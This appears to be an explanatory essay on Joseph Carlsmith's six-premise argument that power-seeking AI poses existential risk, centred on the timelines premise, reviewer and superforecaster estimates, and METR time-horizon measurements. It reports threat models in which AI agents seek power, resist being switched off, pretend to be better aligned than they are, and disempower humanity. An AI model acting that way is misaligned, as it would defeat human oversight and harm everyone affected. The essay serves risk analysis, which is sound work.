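# Shorter AI timelines and the premise that advanced planning AI will be possible by 2070

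## The six-premise argument and what its first premise says

Some researchers worry that humans will build AI agents more capable than themselves, that those agents will pursue objectives nobody intended, and that humanity will permanently lose control of its future to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had made versions of this case before April 2021, when Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided it into six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and raised the figure to above 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

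The argument is about power, which for Carlsmith means roughly anything that helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of objectives, such as money, computing resources and influence over people. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to seek more power and to stop humans from switching it off. A capable agent with the wrong objective would therefore work against the people trying to contain it. Ordinary accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear contamination involve no such opposition, even when the contamination is hard to clean up.

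### The premises and their probabilities

All six premises concern the period up to 2070. Carlsmith judged each one on the assumption that every premise before it is true.

| Premise | Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness (APS systems) | 65% | 65% |
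| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build APS systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
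| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication relies on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain on Saturday, and a 75% chance that the organisers cancel the village fair if it rains. The chance of both rain and a cancellation is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where the upright bar means "given". The chain rule extends this to any number of steps, provided each new factor is conditional on all the earlier ones:

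P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

This multiplication doesn't assume that the events are independent. If the organisers would cancel on a dry day only 5% of the time, the overall chance of a cancellation is 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 33%. Multiplying 40% by that 33% would assume independence and give about 13%, less than half the correct 30%. Carlsmith's factors are conditional probabilities, like the 75% chance of cancellation if it rains. Carlsmith gave this as the reason they can be multiplied in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a March 2022 talk for a lecture series at Harvard. The 80% for Incentives therefore applies only to worlds in which someone can build APS systems by 2070.

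Carlsmith gave the Incentives premise 80% because he expected planning and an understanding of the world to be useful for much of what people want from AI, such as running companies or reasoning about the long term. The remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems do that work instead.

Alignment Difficulty is a comparative premise, and it uses a weaker standard than full alignment. It requires only that a system not seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it actually receives, rather than behave well in every conceivable situation. Carlsmith expected a fully aligned APS system to be very difficult to create, but found the difficulty of meeting this weaker standard much harder to judge. Training that selects strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve much of what is needed, and tests might expose many of the remaining problems before release.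 But machine learning searches for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, and gives developers no direct control over the objectives that produce the behaviour. A system could also pretend to be better aligned than it is.

The probability rises again at High-Impact Failures because the earlier premises already describe a bad situation, in which the dangerous systems are easier to build and people badly want to use them. Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that this premise is false, partly because warning shots, which are harmful but recoverable failures, could prompt a correction, and partly because companies and governments have a strong interest in avoiding trillion-dollar mistakes. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the subjugation of everyone that Disempowerment requires, but a world that has let matters get that far is poorly placed to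 stop them. Carlsmith admitted to having thought little about the last premise.

These numbers are rough. Using low and high estimates for all the premises, Carlsmith got products from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations were salient that day. A three-premise version of the argument, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. This is mild reassurance that using six premises rather than three did not skew the result, although Carlsmith was already used to the longer version by then. The product is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power, or somebody might build a dangerous one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

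The report warns that people may find it hard to imagine actually learning that the earlier premises are true, and so may set the later probabilities as if they had not learned it. This warning applies directly when the first premise starts to look certain.

### What counts as an APS system

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, but they should be able to automate the tasks more or less fully. Because the definition requires only some set of such tasks, a system that beat every human hacker but was mediocre at politics could qualify. So could a system that beat the best individual scientists but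 not the best-equipped human organisations.

Carlsmith set this bar low on purpose. The definition is meant to include everything that might be dangerous, even though it also covers systems that would not be very threatening even in large numbers, and he asks readers to remember this when they assign probabilities. A low bar makes the first premise easier to satisfy, but it also makes satisfying it weaker evidence of danger, so more of the case for danger depends on the later premises.

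Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it does something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner, whatever its internal mechanism. The system need not maximise a mathematical function, hold the same objectives in all circumstances, or have any goals between tasks, and one that can only answer questions can qualify.

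A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real world. A rough test is whether those models let it predict, about as accurately as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or resisted human attempts to switch it off.

Carlsmith's examples show that a system can be an agentic planner without having strategic awareness. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. It lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. Carlsmith placed self-driving cars in roughly the same position, with less confidence. Thermostats and forest fires do not plan at all. Carlsmith left open whether AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video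 game StarCraft, plans, because its long and flexible strategies did not show whether it represented their distant consequences.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was even harder to classify. It had learned to predict human-written text, and Carlsmith could imagine such a system doing something like planning as it produced its output, but did not think the output alone could show whether it was. Writing a good business plan on request would not count as agentic planning unless the system made the plan in order to choose actions that promote its own objectives. Likewise, it might have detailed knowledge of how power works in the world and still lack strategic awareness if it did not use that knowledge to plan. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That judgement is much less secure for the language-model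 agents that came later.

### What the first premise leaves open

The first premise does not require superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. It also does not require human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), terms that writers use for anything from matching one human in all areas to automating every job. Carlsmith's preferred sharper threshold was a world in which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the report does not treat reaching it as necessary for the danger.

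The first premise also does not require anyone to build an APS system. It requires only that building one be "possible and financially feasible", which depends on know-how and cost. If several companies could build an APS system in 2040 and all of them declined, the first premise would be true and the argument would stop at a later step. The Incentives premise covers the reasons to build, and actual use comes in only with the High-Impact Failures premise. The first premise does not require misalignment either, so a perfectly obedient APS system would satisfy it.

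Restatements of the argument do not always preserve these distinctions. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, lists among the preconditions that the systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future". This is a stronger claim than feasibility, and it drops the 2070 deadline. Hadshar also lists situational awareness instead of Carlsmith's strategic awareness. Situational awareness is a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. A model could have one kind of awareness without much of the other, so evidence for Hadshar's preconditions is not necessarily evidence for Carlsmith's first premise.

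### Where the 65% came from

Carlsmith wrote only a few paragraphs about the probability of the first premise, and in the Harvard talk he gave the 65% with almost no argument. The 65% was a personal forecast that drew on investigations at Open Philanthropy by Ajeya Cotra, David Roodman and Tom Davidson. The report also included three quick data points.

The first was Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and other biological quantities as guides, and when developers could afford it. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra spread probability across several of these guides and reserved 10% for the possibility that they all badly underestimate the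 computation required. On the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the result as a high probability of transformative AI this century from essentially every angle. The model put the probability by 2070 at a little over 65%, almost the same as Carlsmith's figure.

The second came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) stood at 54% when Carlsmith wrote. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median answer of 2038. Both dates fall three decades before Carlsmith's deadline, so the Metaculus forecasters presumably put the probability by 2070 well above 65%, at least on their own definitions.

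The third was an expert survey, and it pointed in the opposite direction. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) received responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Other respondents were asked a logically similar question, when machines could take over every occupation, and their answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Forecasts also differed depending on whether researchers were asked for the year by which an event would have a given probability or for its probability by a given year. Carlsmith noted that, depending on the wording, the experts' median probability for 2066 was above 30% or above 50% for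 all tasks, and 3% or 10% for all jobs.

Carlsmith advised against giving these figures much weight, and later surveys support that advice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the all-tasks and all-occupations dates were 104 years apart in the 2022 survey and 69 years apart in the 2023 survey. Because the two dates are for nearly the same event, gaps this large suggest that the researchers surveyed did not have a settled forecast of it.

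None of the three sources was specifically about APS systems. Cotra forecast AI defined by its effect on the world. The survey set a much higher bar for capability, requiring AI to do every task rather than some, but did not mention planning or strategic awareness. So the 65% was a judgement informed by this evidence, not derived from it. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower, thought anything under 10% "weirdly confident", and invited readers to substitute their own number or even a different milestone of AI progress.

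Carlsmith chose 2070 mainly to remind readers that they, or their children, should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The main arguments do not need a deadline, but the probabilities would be higher with a later one, or if the development of sufficiently advanced systems were taken as given. Carlsmith also notes that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from present-day systems.

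The probability of the first premise now looks higher than 65%. Metaculus forecasters have since raised their answer to the question about parity before 2040 from 54% to 96%. In the village fair example, if the forecast simply changed from possible rain to certain rain, only the probability of rain would need correcting, and the 75% chance of cancellation given rain would stay the same. But if the forecast were for a storm starting at dawn, before the organisers had put up their tents, the 75% would change too. Similarly, if Carlsmith's 65% becomes nearly 100%, the other five numbers may also need to change.

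## What reviewers and superforecasters said, 2021 to 2023

Comparing people who disagreed about the first premise is one way to find out whether the later premises depend on it. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probability for each premise. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects twelve of the reviews; a thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, chose not to make theirs public. Carlsmith added one review in October 2022 and another in July 2023, so the twelve reviewers may not all have seen the same AI progress when they wrote.

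### Why the first-premise estimates differed

The reviewers' probabilities for the first premise ranged from 10% to above 99%. The philosopher David Wallace gave the lowest, and suspected that learning to build APS systems would be closely tied to learning to understand their goals. An anonymous academic computer scientist gave the highest, though that answer could also have meant "above 0.99%".

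Some of this spread comes from different ideas of what an APS system is. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave 25% because he expected APS systems to arrive later than other very capable AI. He thought most of the difficulty lay in strategic awareness, and that such long-range planning would be much harder to achieve than a human-level language model. Carlsmith replied that the report's forecast was already for something more advanced than that.

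Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave 30%. Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (both reviews have the questionnaire's title) gives no explicit reason for the number, but it uses a narrower idea of an APS system than Carlsmith's, which allows a collection of systems to qualify. Garfinkel expected automated engineering to be spread across many separate systems, much as thousands of people and many pieces of software build a space station together. He suggested a definition that would exclude a loose network of thousands of models.

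The two also disagreed about planning. For Garfinkel, a system plans when it improves its behaviour by simulating what would happen, without any new experience. AlphaGo does this when it searches through possible sequences of moves, and a longer search generally gives a better move. Without the search, its neural network would pass each position once through a fixed series of layers, and extra time would not improve its answer. Garfinkel concluded that such a network could not plan in the ordinary sense, however large it was. Carlsmith thought that it might run simulations inside its layers and choose based on them, which he would count as planning. Garfinkel also said that the most relevant evidence on whether powerful planning can emerge in training would be models that perform dramatically better when they have more time to think.

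Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave 85%, but to a slightly different claim. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he replaced the APS definition with a broader class: AI systems that can reason long and deeply enough to reach very dangerous technologies, such as nanotechnology. His standard for planning was also easier to meet. He argued that any system able to design something that works in the real world must be directing its reasoning towards consequences, which he called planning.

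Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave the first premise 77%. He started from the observation that language models improved predictably as developers used more computation to train them. In the discussion under the collected reviews, Carlsmith and Kokotajlo agreed that these trends would probably continue for at least the next few tenfold increases in computation, but disagreed about whether the result would be APS systems or only very good text prediction. Carlsmith put the chance of APS systems by 2030 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at 50%. Their estimates for 2070 were much closer, at 65% and 77%, so their estimates for the first premise don't show most of their disagreement about the arrival date. Kokotajlo thought the difference between 20% and 50% mattered little for practical decisions, but Carlsmith thought it could matter a good deal, particularly for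 anyone who believes that early arrival is more dangerous.

The remaining reviewers were the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and Ben Levinstein, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the machine-learning researcher Neel Nanda, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. Their estimates for the first premise were between 55% and 90%.

### Confidence in the first premise did not predict conditional risk

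A reviewer's conditional risk is their probability of catastrophe by 2070 given that APS systems are possible and affordable by then. It equals their overall probability of catastrophe divided by their probability for the first premise. For Carlsmith, this is 5% divided by 65%, or about 8%. The table lists the reviewers in order of their confidence in the first premise.

| Reviewer | First premise | Overall risk by 2070 | Implied conditional risk |
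|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Soares | 85% | above 77% | about 90% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
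| Anonymous computer scientist | above 99% | below 0.001% | about 0.001% or less |

The last column has no clear trend. Wallace was the most sceptical about the first premise but gave a conditional risk more than twice Carlsmith's. Levinstein and Thorstad both gave the first premise 75%, but their conditional risks differed by a factor of several hundred thousand. The highest and lowest conditional risks in the table both came from the six reviewers who gave the first premise 75% or more.

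A rank correlation measures how well two orderings match, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal. Across the twelve reviewers, leaving out Carlsmith, the rank correlation between estimates for the first premise and for conditional risk is about 0.01. Without the computer scientist whose first answer was ambiguous, it rises to about 0.3, but with only eleven reviewers that is still too weak to distinguish from chance.

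Learning that APS systems are possible would not by itself settle several of the reviewers' disputes about the later premises. The software engineer gave 90% for the first premise but only 10% for High-Impact Failures, because they expected warning shots and ordinary feedback to correct problems before they became very expensive. Kokotajlo gave High-Impact Failures 90%, partly because he saw many ways that useful warning shots might never come. Thorstad gave Alignment Difficulty 0.1% and Disempowerment 0.5%. He wanted more of a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek power, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent.

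The implied conditional risks also depend on how people combined their own numbers. Kokotajlo's five later premises multiply to about 57%, below the 84% in the table, because his overall estimate was higher than the product of his six answers. He attributed part of the difference to the multiple-stage fallacy, the tendency of long chains of premises to push estimates too low. People may fail to imagine the earlier premises as true, which Carlsmith had warned about, and they may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. Soares made the same complaint and used three premises instead of six. Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to only 0.4%, and would have guessed a couple of percent. An overall risk of 2% would imply a conditional risk of about 7%, close to Carlsmith's.

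Although the reviewers' timelines and conditional risk estimates show no pattern across the group, a reviewer's estimate could still change if their own timelines changed. Three of the reviewers connected timing to danger in their reasoning.

Aschenbrenner calculated that his overall risk would be about 1.3% instead of 0.5% if he replaced his 25% probability for the timelines premise with Carlsmith's 65% and kept his conditional risk at 2%. But an important part of his optimism about alignment was that he expected APS systems to arrive later than other capable AI. He expected people to have more experience by then, and powerful AI tools that could help with alignment and with containing any APS system that misbehaved. If APS systems arrived before those tools, by his own reasoning his conditional risk should rise too, and the 1.3% would be too low.

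Soares thought most of humanity's chance of survival came from the possibility that it had more time than he expected. When Carlsmith asked how the odds would change if AGI arrived after 2070, Soares said they would be much better.

Kokotajlo put numbers on the connection in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the 2021 post that announced the draft. He gave a 60% chance of APS systems by 2035 and about a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if they came that soon, because AI would probably then improve quickly and there would have been little time for alignment research. Multiplying the two gives a 30% risk from early arrival alone. He expected Carlsmith to accept at least a 10% chance of APS systems by 2035. With the same 50% conditional risk, that gives 5%, which is Carlsmith's estimate for the whole period to 2070 and so leaves no risk from systems that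 arrive after 2035. The argument depends heavily on the 50% figure, which someone with Aschenbrenner's expectations about correction would not accept.

### The superforecasters' two rounds

The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions in tournaments, mostly on short-term questions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment's superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Twenty-one superforecasters did this in September 2022, each working alone. Good Judgment classified ten as AI experts and eleven as non-experts.

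The forecasters' median for the first premise was 67.5%, almost the same as Carlsmith's 65%, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 91.5%. Nine forecasters gave 80% or more, seven gave 35% or less, and only five fell in between. The median was 75% among the AI experts and 60% among the non-experts.

Among the superforecasters, as among the invited reviewers, confidence in the first premise was a poor predictor of conditional risk. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.1 for the eighteen superforecasters who gave a single figure for overall risk. Of the forecasters who gave the first premise a probability of 90% or more, one had an implied conditional risk of about 17% and others about 0.1%.

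Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and revise their answers. Others joined the original twenty-one. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Superforecaster aggregate, May 2023 |
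|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the second round, the medians for the first three premises rose and those for the last three fell, so forecasters rated APS systems as more likely and harder to align, but less likely to take over. The comparison can't show that rapid AI progress caused these changes. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but the panel's membership had also changed and its members had debated the questions. Any of these could have moved the medians. The aggregate also doesn't show which forecasters changed their minds, so surveys after 2023 would need to test whether the same people raise their estimates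 of the first premise and of conditional risk together.

The fall in the Catastrophe median is particularly hard to interpret. In September 2022, nine forecasters put this premise at 95% or higher and eight put it at 20% or lower, with four in between. When opinion is split like this, the median can move a long way without anyone changing their mind. Three new members with low estimates would have lowered it from 76.5% to 50%. Carlsmith regarded the premise as largely a matter of ethics and philosophy, since it concerns how bad the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be, and so saw less reason to defer to forecasters about it.

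Whether conditional risk rose or fell depends on the method. Dividing the overall median by the first-premise median gives about 0.4% in September 2022 and 1.25% in May 2023, roughly a threefold rise. Multiplying the medians of the five later premises gives about 1.3% in September 2022 and 0.3% in May 2023, a fall of about four-fifths.

The methods give different results because the product of medians is generally not the median of products. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, so multiplying the medians gives 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. Some superforecasters also gave an overall risk far from the product of their own answers. One expert's six probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but they put the overall risk at 15%. So these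 data cannot show whether the panel's conditional risk rose or fell as its probability for the first premise rose.

The superforecasters differed from Carlsmith mainly on whether misaligned AI would go on to disempower humanity. Their May 2023 medians for the first four premises multiply to about 10%, not far below Carlsmith's 14%, so they seem to have taken seriously the prospect of misaligned AI causing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. But if that happened, they gave only a 5% chance that the power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity, while Carlsmith gave 40%. Raising the probability of the first premise from 80% to 100% would do little to close that gap.

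Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly after seeing the results. The written arguments had mostly failed to persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is less proven. But he recognised that higher numbers from the panel would have made him more confident, so to be consistent he had to become somewhat less confident when the numbers were lower.

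### Why 80% for APS systems but 40% for AGI

The same panel also answered four questions about AGI. In May 2023 its medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 40% is lower than the 80% for APS systems by the same year because the AGI question set a much higher standard.

That standard came from the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund started the project before FTX collapsed and Open Philanthropy took over the funding. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) describes AGI as a world in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour. Computer programs must be able to do every job that any human can do, including running whole companies, for $25 an hour or less. Carlsmith's definition requires only some set of powerful tasks, and the first premise can be true even if nobody builds such a system, whereas the AGI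 question is whether AGI will exist.

If AGI in this strong sense would also make APS systems possible, as seems likely, the two medians imply that AGI will not have arrived by 2070 in about half of the futures where APS systems are possible by then. In those futures, AI might outperform every scientist or hacker but still be unable to do some jobs, or be too expensive to use for them. Carlsmith accepted that the two numbers were compatible but questioned whether the difference in definitions justified such a large gap. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, thought APS systems were less likely than human-level AI in general.

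Other forecasts by superforecasters were just as sensitive to definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters there gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The Good Judgment panel gave 40% for a very similar milestone, so superforecasters had no settled view of AGI by 2070 either.

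In the panel's fourth question, which assumed that AGI exists by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future potential by 2200. This is almost five times the 1.25% conditional risk implied by their answers about APS systems. The AGI question allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen, and it assumes AI that can replace all human labour, which would have more opportunities to take control than a system that excels only at hacking. The superforecasters also estimated the probability directly, and the catastrophe did not have to satisfy Carlsmith's intermediate premises. The 6% therefore cannot simply replace the conditional risk in Carlsmith's argument.

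## How language models, reasoning models and agents shortened the forecasts

Carlsmith and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether better language models would lead to APS systems or only to very good predictors of text. Developers have since built much stronger language models, trained them to reason through problems, and given them tools for acting on a computer. Each advance weakened a different reason for expecting APS systems to take a long time.

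### What each kind of progress changed

One reason for long timelines was that general ability might require many separate discoveries, with one breakthrough for language, another for arithmetic and another for programming. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already found a regularity that pointed the other way. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell smoothly as developers added computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). For computation C, used efficiently, the relation was roughly

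loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

so ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase cut it by the same proportion again.

In practice, a lower loss brought a broad range of skills, though the formula doesn't show which ones to expect. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also wrote programs and solved school mathematics problems. This breadth made it much harder to argue that each ability needed its own breakthrough, but a model that knows a great deal could still be poor at planning.

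There were also reasons to think text prediction would reach a ceiling. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, however hard the problem, and it learns mainly by imitating people. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%.

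OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Garfinkel had written in a review that dramatic improvement from extra thinking time would be the most relevant evidence on whether powerful planning can emerge in training. Reinforcement learning also weakened the argument from imitation, because a model that learns from correct answers can find methods that no person has written down.

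These gains were uneven. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found one in three metrics, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Reinforcement learning is easy to apply in those fields because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed one.

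The remaining doubt was about long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Someone impressed by a model's answers to single questions could therefore still expect it to fail at a day's work. But small gains in reliability have large effects. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task the model has an even chance of finishing from 69 steps to 693. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish even longer tasks.

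An AI agent is a model that takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result and then chooses its next action. Researchers could measure whether agents were able to complete long tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses an agent's ability as a length of human working time, called a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

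METR starts with more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

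The model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools and passes back the result of each action. METR checks the attempts for cheating and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. If k were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date to see how long a doubling takes.

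A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on those tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still reliably succeed at some and reliably fail at others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

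### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. If that pace had continued, the longest horizon in November 2026 would have been about six hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

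The doubling time had already shortened before 2026, from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in the first part of 2025, according to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks this had started to look too low, as Cotra described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from about five hours for the model it replaced. But METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks and reported a horizon of 27 hours, which was close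 to Cotra's original forecast, although measured on different tasks.

Two reanalyses tested METR's calculation. One, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress.

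In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive, but it casts little doubt on growth since March 2025, when the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

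A bigger problem is that the tasks omit features of ordinary professional work. People in METR's study come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelance contractor, while professionals usually draw on months of conversations and familiarity with a project. The tasks also have clear instructions and definite measures of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people, rather than a program, judged the work as a whole.

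METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined horizons outside software development, including in self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. These horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, which would be too low for much paid work. METR also publishes horizons at 80% reliability, which are shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

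### The dated forecasts

Cotra's 2020 model was one of the sources behind Carlsmith's 65%. In August 2022, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Part of the change came from continued progress in deep learning, and part came from using a more specific and somewhat lower bar, AI that could automate research and so bring about the larger transformation.

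Metaculus forecasters now give a 96% probability to human-machine parity before 2040. The question describes an exam in which a machine competes with graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. The exam demands a lot of knowledge and reasoning, but it doesn't require the machine to carry out plans in the world.

The most detailed series of forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's draft. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario describes the single course of events its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later.

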